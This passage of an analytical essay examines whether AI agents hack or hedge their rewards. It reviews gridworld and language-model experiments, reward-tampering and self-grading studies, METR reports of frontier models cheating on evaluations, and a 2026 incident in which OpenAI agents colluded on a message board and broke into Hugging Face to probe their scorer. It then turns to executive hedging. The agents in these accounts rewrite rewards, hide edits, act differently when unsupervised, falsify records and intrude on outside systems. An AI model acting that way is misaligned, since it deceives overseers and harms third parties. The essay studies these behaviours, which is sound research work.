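In another world, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a piece of gold and loses 1 for every step. On the way is a flask of whisky, which gives 5 points but makes most of the agent's later moves random. The observed and hidden scores are the same here, so an agent that is good at collecting reward should walk around the flask. Rainbow drank the whisky when it used Q-learning, its usual method, but learned to avoid the flask when the researchers replaced Q-learning with Sarsa. They did not test A2C because it does not explore in the way that the whisky disrupts.

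Q-learning's value estimates leave out the change in the agent's behaviour after drinking. They assume it will walk straight to the gold, so they treat the whisky as a gain of 5. Sarsa's estimates include the stumbling, so the two algorithms differ in the same way as the theory's ignorant and realistic agents. The results matched the theory's predictions.

The same ignorance helped in a third world, where one square on the way to the goal shuts the agent down half the time and a button disables the shutdown. A2C, which learns from its actual behaviour as Sarsa does, learned to press the button, while Rainbow with Q-learning did not. The results depend on details, though. Rainbow left the button alone only after a small change to how it recorded interrupted moves, and it quickly learned to avoid the whisky when it looked three steps ahead instead of one.

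### The same worlds with language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these worlds into text and gave them to four language models, without any training on the tasks. Each episode lasted at most 50 steps. The average scores for watering tomatoes were:

| | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
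| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Highest possible (approximate) | 55 | 15 |

The models with the highest observed reward watered the fewest tomatoes, which would happen if they spent part of their time under the bucket. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gaps between observed reward and actual watering as consistent with exploiting the observation.

This does not show that the models were seeking reward. The prompts showed them the grid, the letter that represented them, the four possible moves and their last few steps. The prompts did not mention tomatoes or reward, so a model could have walked into the bucket without knowing that this raised its score. GPT-5-mini also collected less than a quarter of the reward available to it, a poor result for a model trying to maximise reward.

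Çağatan and Zhao tested whether missing instructions explained the failures, using a world in which a boat should complete laps but can earn reward by moving back and forth over one arrow. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.06 without instructions and 21.96 when told to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without instructions. They conclude that unclear instructions are not the main cause of the failures. But telling the weaker model its goal closed slightly more than half the gap between the two models' scores, so misunderstanding seems to be a large part of the cause.

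All four models appeared to solve the whisky task, with scores between 43.81 and 47.87. The paper gives the highest possible score as about 45, so GPT-5-mini's 47.87 is suspicious. Drinking the whisky gives a reward of 5, and the model may have drunk it in some episodes and reached the gold anyway. If so, its high score doesn't show whether it would avoid damaging itself.

In the shutdown world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had by far the best hidden score, 41.27, because it did not avoid the shutdown square. Its written reasoning shows that it mistook the letter marking the square, I, for an item to collect. After being shut down there, it concluded that it must have picked the item up. A model that turned down a hedge could likewise look safe only because it had misunderstood the situation.

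### Training on the observed reward

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in four of the worlds, which did not include tomatoes or whisky. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both observed and hidden reward. After training, the two larger models earned an observed reward of about 22 in the boat world, but their hidden reward was near 0 out of a possible 50.

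In another world, taking a shortcut lowers the observed reward by 30 only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. The hidden score subtracts 30 for the shortcut whether or not the supervisor is present. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, though the researchers had to stop its training early.

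The gap is 15 for both models, exactly what results from taking the shortcut in every unsupervised episode. But the two models probably behave differently, and the larger one's behavior is more worrying despite its better hidden score. Its observed reward of 40 is about the maximum, which an agent can reach only by avoiding the penalty when the supervisor is present, so it seems to have learned to take the shortcut only when unsupervised. The smaller model's lower reward suggests that it took the shortcut regardless and incurred the penalty half the time.

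Training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's hidden score in this world from −62.5 to about 25, mainly because the model learned to reach the goal at all. The paper's claim that training fails to improve hidden performance is therefore overstated. Training made the models better at the task, but it also opened a gap between the reward they earned and what the designers wanted.

The gap remained after several attempts to remove it. The researchers gave more precise credit for individual steps, encouraged the models to explore, let them remember more of their past moves and rewarded more varied output. They think the models are competent enough to find an obvious source of reward immediately, and so never discover the safe alternative.

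### From flattery to editing the reward

Unlike those worlds, the experiment in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) let the agent rewrite its reward function. Researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating. The series began with echoing a user's political views and later included altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the final test, a setting it had never been trained in, the model had access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward.

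The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance cannot explain the difference.

Retraining the model not to flatter users made it tamper far less often, but still more often than the model that had never been trained on the series. Training it to be harmless made no significant difference.

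Anthropic stresses that the setting was artificial. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training and gave it a private place to plan. The experiment shows that small-scale cheating can lead to tampering, but gives little evidence of how often this happens under normal conditions.

In the example that Anthropic published, the model gave itself a perfect score of 100 whatever happened. The theory predicts this for an agent that values the edited numbers, because such an agent has no reason to stop at a balanced hedge. The other 44 edits may have looked different.

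### What else a model learns when it cheats

Reward hacking may also affect behaviour that has nothing to do with reward. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models in a setting where they could learn to hack their reward, and tested them for other kinds of misbehaviour. This misbehaviour clearly increased at about the time a model began to hack, and did not increase in models that never learned to hack.

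That comparison alone doesn't prove that hacking caused the change, because the models that learned to hack may have differed in other ways. In a second, more persuasive test, the researchers told some models during training that the hacking was acceptable in that context. These models also hacked, but they scored about the same on the tests of wider misbehaviour as models that had never hacked.

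The researchers then tried to produce the same effect by training a model on documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed that belief much more often afterwards, even under hostile questioning and in debate, but the training did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

If these results carry over to hedging, an agent that discovers a forbidden way to insure itself might learn to break rules more generally, while an agent with permission to hedge might not. Permission would not solve moral hazard, however.

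Clear prohibitions may help as well. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and tells agents which files they must not change, including the program that evaluates them. In preliminary runs, strict instructions to work scientifically reduced cheating when combined with limits on what the agent could do. *BAITBENCH* did not repeat these runs across many agents, so the size and reliability of the effect are unknown.

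### How far these results can be trusted

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates 19 studies on whether the test measures what it claims to measure, whether it covers all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. It gives the reward-tampering experiment the middle rating, "proceed with caution", on all three. Based on this experiment and a second study of models that game their instructions, it calls the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible".

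That label describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of harm. The tampering study scored lower mainly because its training was so artificial. None of the 19 studies got the top rating for whether their findings hold outside the laboratory, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers could ever earn it for the most dangerous behaviours. Incidents in 2026 provide some evidence from real use, but without the controls of an experiment.

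They stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so they did not rate the language-model gridworlds. The gridworlds would have trouble meeting their first standard, which is that a test of reward hacking should establish that the agent knows what its reward is. The Anthropic experiment does better because the model could read the code that set its reward.

### Models that grade their own work

Some training methods openly give the system control over its reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested the consequences with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles. There were three versions of the training:

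- In the control version, the reward was an outside measure of accuracy.
- In the "honest" version, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect its reward.
- In the "selfgrade" version, the model's grade was its reward.

Each model trained for 500 rounds. On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade version climbed to about 0.95 out of 1, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an outside reward, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The model had learned to give itself high marks without learning to write better summaries.

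If honest work earns at most 0.2 per round and a top grade earns 1, giving the top grade earns at least 0.8 more each round. Africa and Ting prove the general result for agents that can always choose the maximum.

Taking the grade out of the reward reduced the inflation but didn't end it. On summaries, the grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in the selfgrade version and about 0.55 in the honest one, so more than half of the excess in the selfgrade version was ordinary overconfidence. On the other two tasks, where right and wrong are clear, the honest version showed almost no inflation.

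Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while overrating itself, so inflating the grade did not always ruin the work. Africa and Ting suggest that such a model treats good work and high grades as two separate sources of reward. They also suspect that vague tasks make the "sure-thing payoff" of a high grade more attractive. That would be close to hedging, but the experiment can't show whether a model is hedging. A top grade is both certain and higher than the honest reward, so a risk-neutral model would choose it too.

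### Why self-scoring sometimes works

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) got better results from self-scoring. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 examples written by people and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new question and scored each from 0 to 5, and they trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. They did this twice, each time with the newest model as the judge.

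The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% before the self-scored training to 15.38% and then 20.44%. It also got better at scoring responses. It did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues think the method mostly helps a model use its existing knowledge better.

The system set its own scores but controlled little else. A fixed model wrote the new questions, Claude 2 helped decide when to stop each round of training, and GPT-4 judged the results. The researchers also compared some answers.

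Comparing pairs of answers also removes the incentive that spoiled the work in Africa and Ting's experiment. If the model adds 1 to the scores of both answers, the same one wins. If it gives every answer a 5, the researchers discard the pairs as ties and the model learns nothing from them. A self-written hedge that added 2 points whenever a question was hard would fail for the same reason. Every answer to that question would get the points, so they would not affect which one the model learned to prefer. Comparing answers does not protect against errors that favour one answer over another, such as a bias towards long ones.

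Two rounds are also too few to reveal slow drift. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that the better and worse answers in such training become increasingly alike. The model learns from the difference between them, so this drift eventually halts learning rather than causing runaway reward.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version of self-rewarding in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. If a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, the first gets −0.51 and the second −0.92, so training makes the first even more likely, whether or not it is right. The model's output becomes more predictable, which could be mistaken for caution, but the reward does not measure risk.

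### Reward code written by models

In other systems, such as Eureka (2023), a language model writes a reward function as code, and another agent, either a robot or a simulated one, trains on it. *RF-Agent* (2026) has the model describe an idea, turn it into code and revise the code using feedback on how the previous version performed. The code has to return the total reward and a list of its components. The list would make a hedge easier to find, because one component would rise whenever the others fell.

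*ENPIRE* (2026) applies this to real robots. In one task, a coding agent had to write a program that recognises from camera images whether a zip tie is fastened. People recorded a few minutes of successes and failures and specified how accurate and fast the program must be. The agent chose its own methods and met the 150-millisecond time limit.

The outside check was a set of labelled images. The agent could study its failures but could not train on the test images or change how the system calculated the results. These restrictions protect the measurement from tampering, but not entirely from overfitting. If the failures come from the test images, an agent that revises its program often enough can end up fitting it to those images.

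*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, warns that editing a reward can change both the experiment and the standard used to judge it. A robot might then appear to improve because its reward became easier to earn. One system in the survey guards against this with an objective that nobody can change during the experiment and a measurement that the agent does not control. Another writes the reward once, before training, so results can't influence it. This keeps the reward from drifting, but it also means a bad first draft can't be corrected.

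### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Self-improving agents can change even more. The Darwin Gödel Machine lets an agent rewrite its own logic, prompts and surrounding software, and guides these changes by measuring how well the agent does on tasks. Hyperagents, a later system, also lets the agent edit the procedure that produces its next edit.

*SelfSearch* (2026) builds on the design of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its agent may change its whole code repository, including its instructions and tools, but it can't edit the records of its actions, the set-up of each task or the grading, which are kept outside the repository. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) works out when an agent can safely adopt its own modifications. It also keeps the reward fixed, and its basic setting assumes that the tasks users bring do not depend on the agent. Without this assumption,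 an agent could seem to improve by attracting easier work. The assumption resembles the bar on hedging events that the agent can influence.

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) reports the closest experiment to an agent revising its own objective. Claude Opus 5 repeatedly improved a program over 15 sessions, guided by a short statement of values. The "openness" statement favoured bold changes over safe ones. Its opposite, "conservation", produced smaller and simpler programs. In the main experiment, the system restored the statement before each session. Across six tasks, agents with the openness statement did better than agents with no values, and agents with the conservation statement did worse.

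In another test, on one programming contest problem, the agents could rewrite their values in every session. The differences between groups shrank to about a third of their earlier size. Agents that began with openness did worse than before and agents that began with conservation did better, so editing their values did not simply make agents bolder or more cautious. The value statements grew to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the task.

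The agents' reward came from a separate scorer, not from the value statement. The agents could not alter this scorer, which measured every program on data they had not seen. The drift therefore affected how the agents worked but not what counted as success. If the rewritten statement had also set the score, a worse program could have received a higher score than a better one.

### The missing experiment

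None of these studies tests whether an agent will change its reward to reduce risk. Most of the systems studied aim for the highest average reward or follow instructions, so a balanced hedge has no value for them. When an agent could raise its own reward, the change that made the reward certain also made it larger. No experiment that separates the motive to reduce risk from the motive to get more reward is widely known, though one may exist.

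The careful worker from the section on decision theory, which earns 100 for success and can give up 10 to raise its chance of success from 60% to 90%, would be enough for a simple one. The experimenter offers the worker a hedge and charges a fee of 1. The fee matters because it gives a risk-neutral agent a reason to refuse a hedge that would otherwise leave it indifferent. For agents that follow the theory, with a risk tolerance of 100 in the risk-averse case, the predictions are:

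| Hedge offered | Risk-neutral agent | Risk-averse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Small (−6 on success, +54 on failure) | Refuses, because 79 is less than 80 | Accepts, because 78.2 is more than 74.1, and still takes care |
| Perfect (−10 / +90), with care compulsory | Refuses, because 79 is less than 80 | Accepts, because 79 is more than 74.1 |
| Perfect (−10 / +90), with care optional | Accepts and stops taking care, for 89 instead of 80 | Accepts and stops taking care, for 89 instead of 74.1 |

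The last row shows that if an experimenter offered only the perfect hedge and left the agent free to be careless, both agents would accept, and the experimenter might mistake a profitable exploit for a wish to avoid risk. Offering the small hedge separates these motives. It also tests the theory, which predicts that the risk-averse agent will buy the small hedge and keep working carefully.

In a second version, the agent would write the small hedge into its own reward function instead of buying it. The experimenter would allow only edits that leave the average recorded reward for careful work unchanged, since an unrestricted agent could write in the maximum reward. If the learning algorithm receives the edited reward, as in ordinary training, the risk-averse agent should make the edit despite the fee. If the algorithm receives the original reward, the agent gains nothing from the edit and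 should keep its 1. A risk-neutral agent should refuse the edit in both cases.

Small agents trained with an exponential utility function would be the easiest to interpret. Current frontier models are nearly risk-neutral when little is at stake, so most of them would probably turn down the small hedge. Telling them to be risk-averse would mainly test whether they follow instructions, which is also a weakness of Hudson's experiment on disabling a monitor. Small language models that researchers have already trained to choose cautiously would be better subjects, and they could be compared with the same models before that training.

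The experimenter could also make care compulsory during training, let the agent get used to the perfect hedge, and then make care optional. If the agent's success rate then fell from 90% to 60%, or to zero where it could fail on purpose, that would show that a hedge can pass every test in training and become harmful once the agent can influence the event.

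## Observations of deployed AI systems

Testers and developers have repeatedly seen frontier models interfere with the tests that score them. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Some of the models were also available to the public, but these cases all happened during evaluations, so they can't show whether reward hacking arises under natural conditions, which Uuk and colleagues regard as unconfirmed.

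### Three reasons to interfere with a score

A model might interfere with its scoring to get a higher score, to find out how the scorer works, or to protect itself against a low score. Only the last is hedging. Bhattacharjya and Marinescu treat gathering information as a separate operation.

The difference matters because an agent can value information without being risk-averse. Suppose an agent can submit either a cheated answer or an honest partial one. The cheated answer earns 100 if the scorer checks only the answer, and nothing if it also checks the method. The honest answer earns 60 either way. If the agent thinks the two kinds of scorer are equally likely, cheating earns 50 on average, so a risk-neutral agent submits the honest answer.

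If the agent can first find out which scorer it faces, it will get 100 half the time and 60 the other half, an average of 80. It should give up as much as 20 for this knowledge, but its score becomes less certain, since it was previously sure of getting 60. A balanced hedge instead makes the total steadier without raising its average.

### Cheating on METR's tests

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) described models that tried to get impossibly high scores on programming and AI research tasks. Some changed the tests or the scoring code, and others gained access to an answer used to check their work. The models showed awareness that users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked about it.

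These cases look like attempts to get more reward, as in Anthropic's tampering experiment. The aim of protecting against failure doesn't explain an impossibly high score, though a risk-averse agent might also seek one if it could.

A year later, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. It counted a run as cheating if the model improved its performance by exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies. The aim was to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. The result depended on how METR treated the cheating:

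| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. It also warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

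In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. In another, it found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The first is an example of information gathering, but the information is useful mainly because it helps the model pass the tests. In neither example did the model give up some of its score to make the rest more certain. GPT-5.6 Sol was also nearly risk-neutral in the gambling tests described earlier, so hedging by this model would be surprising.

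METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on non-public information.

Developers also describe cheating in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. A machine-generated summary of an earlier METR report, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), mentions an Anthropic system card in which a model widened a confidence interval to make a cheated answer look plausible. The wider interval was meant to hide the cheating from a reviewer. It gave the model nothing if the reviewer saw through it, so it wasn't a hedge against getting caught, even though people often call vague estimates hedging.

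### The agents that studied their scorer

The most detailed evidence about motives comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which required each agent to attack a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

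*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

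Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts, rejecting any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. Many therefore set out to learn how the scorer worked, and thought Hugging Face might hold useful clues. An AI model classified the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning around the time they joined the attack. An agent could have several:

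| Apparent reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified about 60 of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and found the two motives hard to separate.

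At face value, these figures support the second reading, that the agents were reducing uncertainty about the score. But much like the agent in the example, they had a cheated answer that would earn full marks from one kind of scorer and nothing from another, and they needed the information to get that answer accepted. In at least 96 transcripts, agents also ran small tests of falsifying the records of their own actions. Bhattacharjya and Marinescu would call this control, because the agent tries to determine the outcome of the scorer's check instead of learning about it.

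OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for answers, naming attempts to look up solutions online as a primary cause. It also says that many agents were still continuing the attack days after they had found the flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation, according to a passage quoted by ZeroPath, a security company. The accounts differ over what the agents were looking for, but in all of them the agents were trying to pass the evaluation.

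The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how they had obtained the flag, so the attack did not raise their scores.

The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. This pattern is consistent with both insurance against an almost certain zero and risk neutrality. A risk-neutral agent would also cheat most on the hardest tasks, because it has the most to gain there. Cheating can raise its chance of passing by up to 100 percentage points if it has no honest chance, but by at most 10 if its honest chance is 90%.

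### Habits from training

Some of the searching may not have had a clear purpose. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often couldn't explain how the attack would help them, beyond a broad hope of finding something interesting.

OpenAI reports that attempts to find hidden files and evaluation code became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. The training reinforced this behaviour, which may partly explain why the agents looked for the scorer.

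Agents also seem to have searched widely when stuck before they took an interest in the scorer. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent that, in May 2026, left a note asking other agents to upload a file it needed but couldn't reach. The agent was trying to finish its task, and OpenAI's description gives no sign that it was thinking about how it would be scored.

Only OpenAI has examined the role of training, because the outside investigation didn't cover it. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a LessWrong commentary, criticises the technical report for including almost none of the models' own reasoning, though OpenAI's blog post quotes some. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to check whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

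### What looked most like insurance

ExploitGym is a poor test of risk aversion because an agent either passes or fails, with no middle score that a cautious agent could accept in exchange for certainty. If nothing else counts in its reward, an agent that maximises average utility will choose the approach most likely to pass, regardless of its risk tolerance.

Several agents reasoned in ways that resemble hedging. One planned to test a method of tampering with the scorer as it submitted its answer, but called off the test. It was more than 90% confident in the flag it already had. It estimated that tampering would help in less than 5% of cases and had a more than 10%, perhaps more than 20%, chance of ruining its submission. The decision was cautious, but a risk-neutral agent with the same estimates would have made it too.

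Another agent decided to exploit some infrastructure "as a backup" in case its task was impossible. This is hedging in the everyday sense, but it differs from a balanced hedge, which reduces the payoff when things go well, because a backup raises the chance of success. If the main plan works 20% of the time and the backup works in half of the remaining cases, the agent's chance of passing rises to 60%. Any agent that wants to pass would prefer to have the backup, whatever its attitude to risk.

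The closest thing to an insurance contract was a deal between two agents that were each maintaining an altered copy of the program they had to attack. Each agreed to monitor the other's copy and restore it if necessary, so that the work would survive if one of them crashed. As in mutual insurance, each agent's help would be most valuable when the other had failed. But the deal protected the work from loss and didn't compensate either agent for a low score. Economists call this self-protection, and it can be worthwhile even for a risk-neutral agent. Wijk and colleagues found very few explicit trades of this kind.

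Other agents took large risks with their own tasks. Many had already seen the flag in a way they thought was forbidden, and expected the scorer to fail them. Agents on the board recruited them for experiments that could end their runs but might reveal something useful to the others. One agent agreed after reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero", which would leave it almost nothing to lose.

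These sacrifices bear on the earlier argument that copies of a model could insure each other if they valued each other's pay. Many agents helped others to their own disadvantage, and some described this as altruism. But an OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, and they may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Their behaviour makes mutual insurance more plausible, but no documented agent arranged to receive anything if it failed.

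### Why a hedge could go unnoticed

None of these METR and OpenAI accounts documents a case of hedging. The agents' pursuit of a higher score explains most of the behaviour, and they gathered information to help them achieve it. The accounts run only to August 2026, and this section relies on a second-hand description of the one system card it mentions, so other system cards or later reports could contain a case.

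The investigators also weren't looking for hedges. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve searches of the full set of transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving people, tampering with records and helping other agents, but none for attempts to make a score more certain. METR counts behaviour on its own tests as cheating only if it improves the model's performance, and a balanced hedge doesn't have to improve performance.

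The cases are also highly selected. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and the transcripts come mainly from the roughly 1,200 that used the message board. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. OpenAI limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They say they have disclosed any other removals by OpenAI that were important to their conclusions.

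Written reasoning may also be better evidence of some motives than of others. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) says that when a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always revealed that it was doing so. Working out how a scorer operates takes a lot of reasoning, so it would probably show up in a transcript. Acting on a preference for the safer of two options takes much less, so an agent could do it without writing anything about risk.

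## Observations of people and firms that hedge their own incentives

Clear cases of hedging are hard to find among AI systems, but company executives have hedged their pay for decades. Boards pay them in shares so that they gain and lose along with the shareholders. *Balancing the Scales* (Darmanin, Mbom and Greenwald, 2024) reports that share-based awards make up 71% of the pay of chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. An executive who hedges those shares is an agent offsetting an objective that a principal set.

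### How executives hedge their shares

In 1994, Bankers Trust arranged a swap for Lorne Weil, the chief executive of Autotote. The bank took any gain on 500,000 of his shares, worth $13.4 million. In return, it covered any loss and paid him interest at a rate tied to what banks charge each other. Autotote's share price then fell by 20%, which would have cost him about $2.7 million without the swap. Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy (2009), in *Insiders’ Use of Hedging Instruments*, credit this deal with helping to start an industry.

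A later product, the zero-cost collar, sets a floor and a ceiling on what the shares are worth to their owner. Suppose an executive owns a share priced at 100. She buys the right to sell it for 90 in a year and pays for this by giving someone else the right to buy it for 120.

| Share price after a year | Payout of the collar | Executive's total |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | +30 | 90 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
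| 150 | −30 | 120 |

A prepaid variable forward gives similar protection and pays cash up front. In an exchange fund, executives from many companies pool their shares and each owns part of the pool. Unlike a sale, these contracts let executives put off paying tax and keep their votes and dividends.

A collar can make an executive bolder or more cautious, depending on the share price. Suppose the price has fallen to 90 shortly before the collar ends, and she can approve a project that will either raise it by 20 or lower it by 40, with equal probability. Shareholders would lose 10 a share on average, but the collar guarantees her 90, so she would end up with either 110 or 90 and can gain but not lose. If the price is 120 instead, she gains nothing from a further rise and may reject a project that shareholders would want. Her gamble at 90 lowers the average outcome, unlike the bolder choices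 in the section on decision theory, which raised it.

### What happened after executives hedged

Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon (2001), in *Managerial Ownership, Incentive Contracting, and the Use of Zero-Cost Collars*, found that collars and swaps generally involved high-ranking insiders and reduced their effective ownership by about 25% on average. The sample included only 85 collars. The 2009 study, a preliminary draft, covers more than 2,000 hedges by over 1,000 insiders at more than 900 companies from 1996 to 2006. It compares their share returns with those of companies of similar size in the same industry:

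| | Average part of holdings hedged | Relative return in the year before | Relative return in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collars | 31% | +40% | −22% |
| Prepaid forwards | 28% | +17% | −8% |
| Exchange funds | 9% | +37% | +11% |

The poor returns after collars might reflect moral hazard, or the executives may have known that bad news was coming and bought protection. Bettis and colleagues favour the second explanation, at least in part. Companies whose executives used collars or forwards were more likely to face shareholder lawsuits afterwards and to correct their published accounts. Exchange funds can take months to set up, which makes them a poor way to profit from inside knowledge, and the shares put into them did well.

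The size of the hedges is also evidence against moral hazard. An executive who hedges 31% of her shares still bears most of any loss. In the earlier example, a hedge covering 31% of the difference between success and failure would not have changed the careful worker's behaviour. However, real executives may change their behaviour at a lower level of hedging, and some hedged nearly everything, which an average does not show.

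None of this rules out moral hazard. The executives chose whether and when to hedge, so the comparison is affected both by what they knew when they hedged and by how they behaved afterwards. The exchange funds come closest in these data to insurance that did not reduce care, but the study measures share prices, not care. To separate the two effects, researchers would need some executives to receive hedges for reasons unrelated to their companies' prospects.

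Risk aversion may not explain much of the hedging either. Executives of companies with volatile share prices should gain the most from a hedge, but Bettis and colleagues did not find more hedging at those companies.

This matters for AI because an agent may know more about its own work than its principal does. Suppose the careful worker's hedge, which takes 10 from the worker on success and gives it 90 on failure, averages zero at a 90% chance of success. If the worker privately knows the chance is only 50%, it gains 40 on average from the hedge, so even a risk-neutral agent would want it. A request for a hedge can therefore be a sign that the agent expects to fail, even if it has no plan to behave differently.

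### Hedging the market and hedging the company

The value of an executive's shares depends on both the stock market and her company's performance. She can influence the company but not the market, so hedging company risk has different effects from hedging market risk.

Suppose good management adds 20 to the value of an executive's shares but takes effort that is as bad for her as losing 10, while the market adds or subtracts 50 with equal probability. If she is a CARA agent with a risk tolerance of 100, a hedge that removes the market's effect is worth about 12 to her. She still gains 10 from managing well, so her behaviour doesn't change. If she instead swaps the whole return on her shares for a fixed sum, managing well takes the same effort but earns her nothing. This is the loss of care described in the section on decision theory. Bettis and colleagues cite a 2007 theoretical paper by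 Celen and Ozerturk that shows swaps can completely undo the incentives from owning shares.

Companies seem to leave most executives to hedge market risk themselves. In *Incentive Compensation When Executives Can Hedge the Market*, Garvey and Milbourn (2003) try to explain why companies rarely adjust executive pay to remove the market's influence. They argue that executives can remove it through their own investments, and find that market risk has little effect on the use of share-based pay for the average executive. Younger and less wealthy executives have more trouble hedging privately, and Garvey and Milbourn find strong evidence that companies adjust pay for them, in effect hedging on their behalf.

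This evidence is indirect, because what executives can do is inferred from how companies pay them. Still, it suggests that principals can tolerate hedges on events outside the agent's control.

But even a market hedge can change behaviour if the executive chooses which risks the company takes. Suppose project A earns 20 on average, plus or minus 50 depending on whether a new product works. Project B earns 15 on average, plus or minus 50 depending on the market. Without a hedge, A is worth about 8 to her and B about 3, so she chooses A. If she can hedge the market, B is worth 15 and she switches. Shareholders who own many companies would prefer A, because it earns more on average and one product's failure matters little to them. An AI agent that could insure only some of its tasks might likewise favour those. The machine learning system that changed its settings to suit a new third task made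 a similar switch, although here the cause is risk aversion.

### Lenders who gain from default

A lender can insure a loan with a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the borrower defaults. The lender usually has a say in whether a struggling borrower gets more time or a smaller debt, so it can influence whether the swap pays out.

Suppose a company owes a lender 100 and can't pay in full. It offers 70 to settle the debt, while bankruptcy would give the lender 40. An uninsured lender accepts the 70. But if the lender holds a swap that covers its whole loss of 60 in bankruptcy and pays nothing for a voluntary settlement, it would get 100 in bankruptcy, so it refuses the offer. Any payout above 30, half the loss, would make it refuse. With a payout of 120, the lender would get 160 in bankruptcy and would prefer that even to full repayment.

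Lawyers and economists call such a lender an empty creditor, because it keeps the legal rights of a creditor without the usual interest in the borrower's survival. It is the clearest counterpart in finance to the worker that prefers to fail. The hedge in this example can cause harm even if it pays no more than the lender loses in bankruptcy, because the lender would also lose some money if the borrower avoided bankruptcy.

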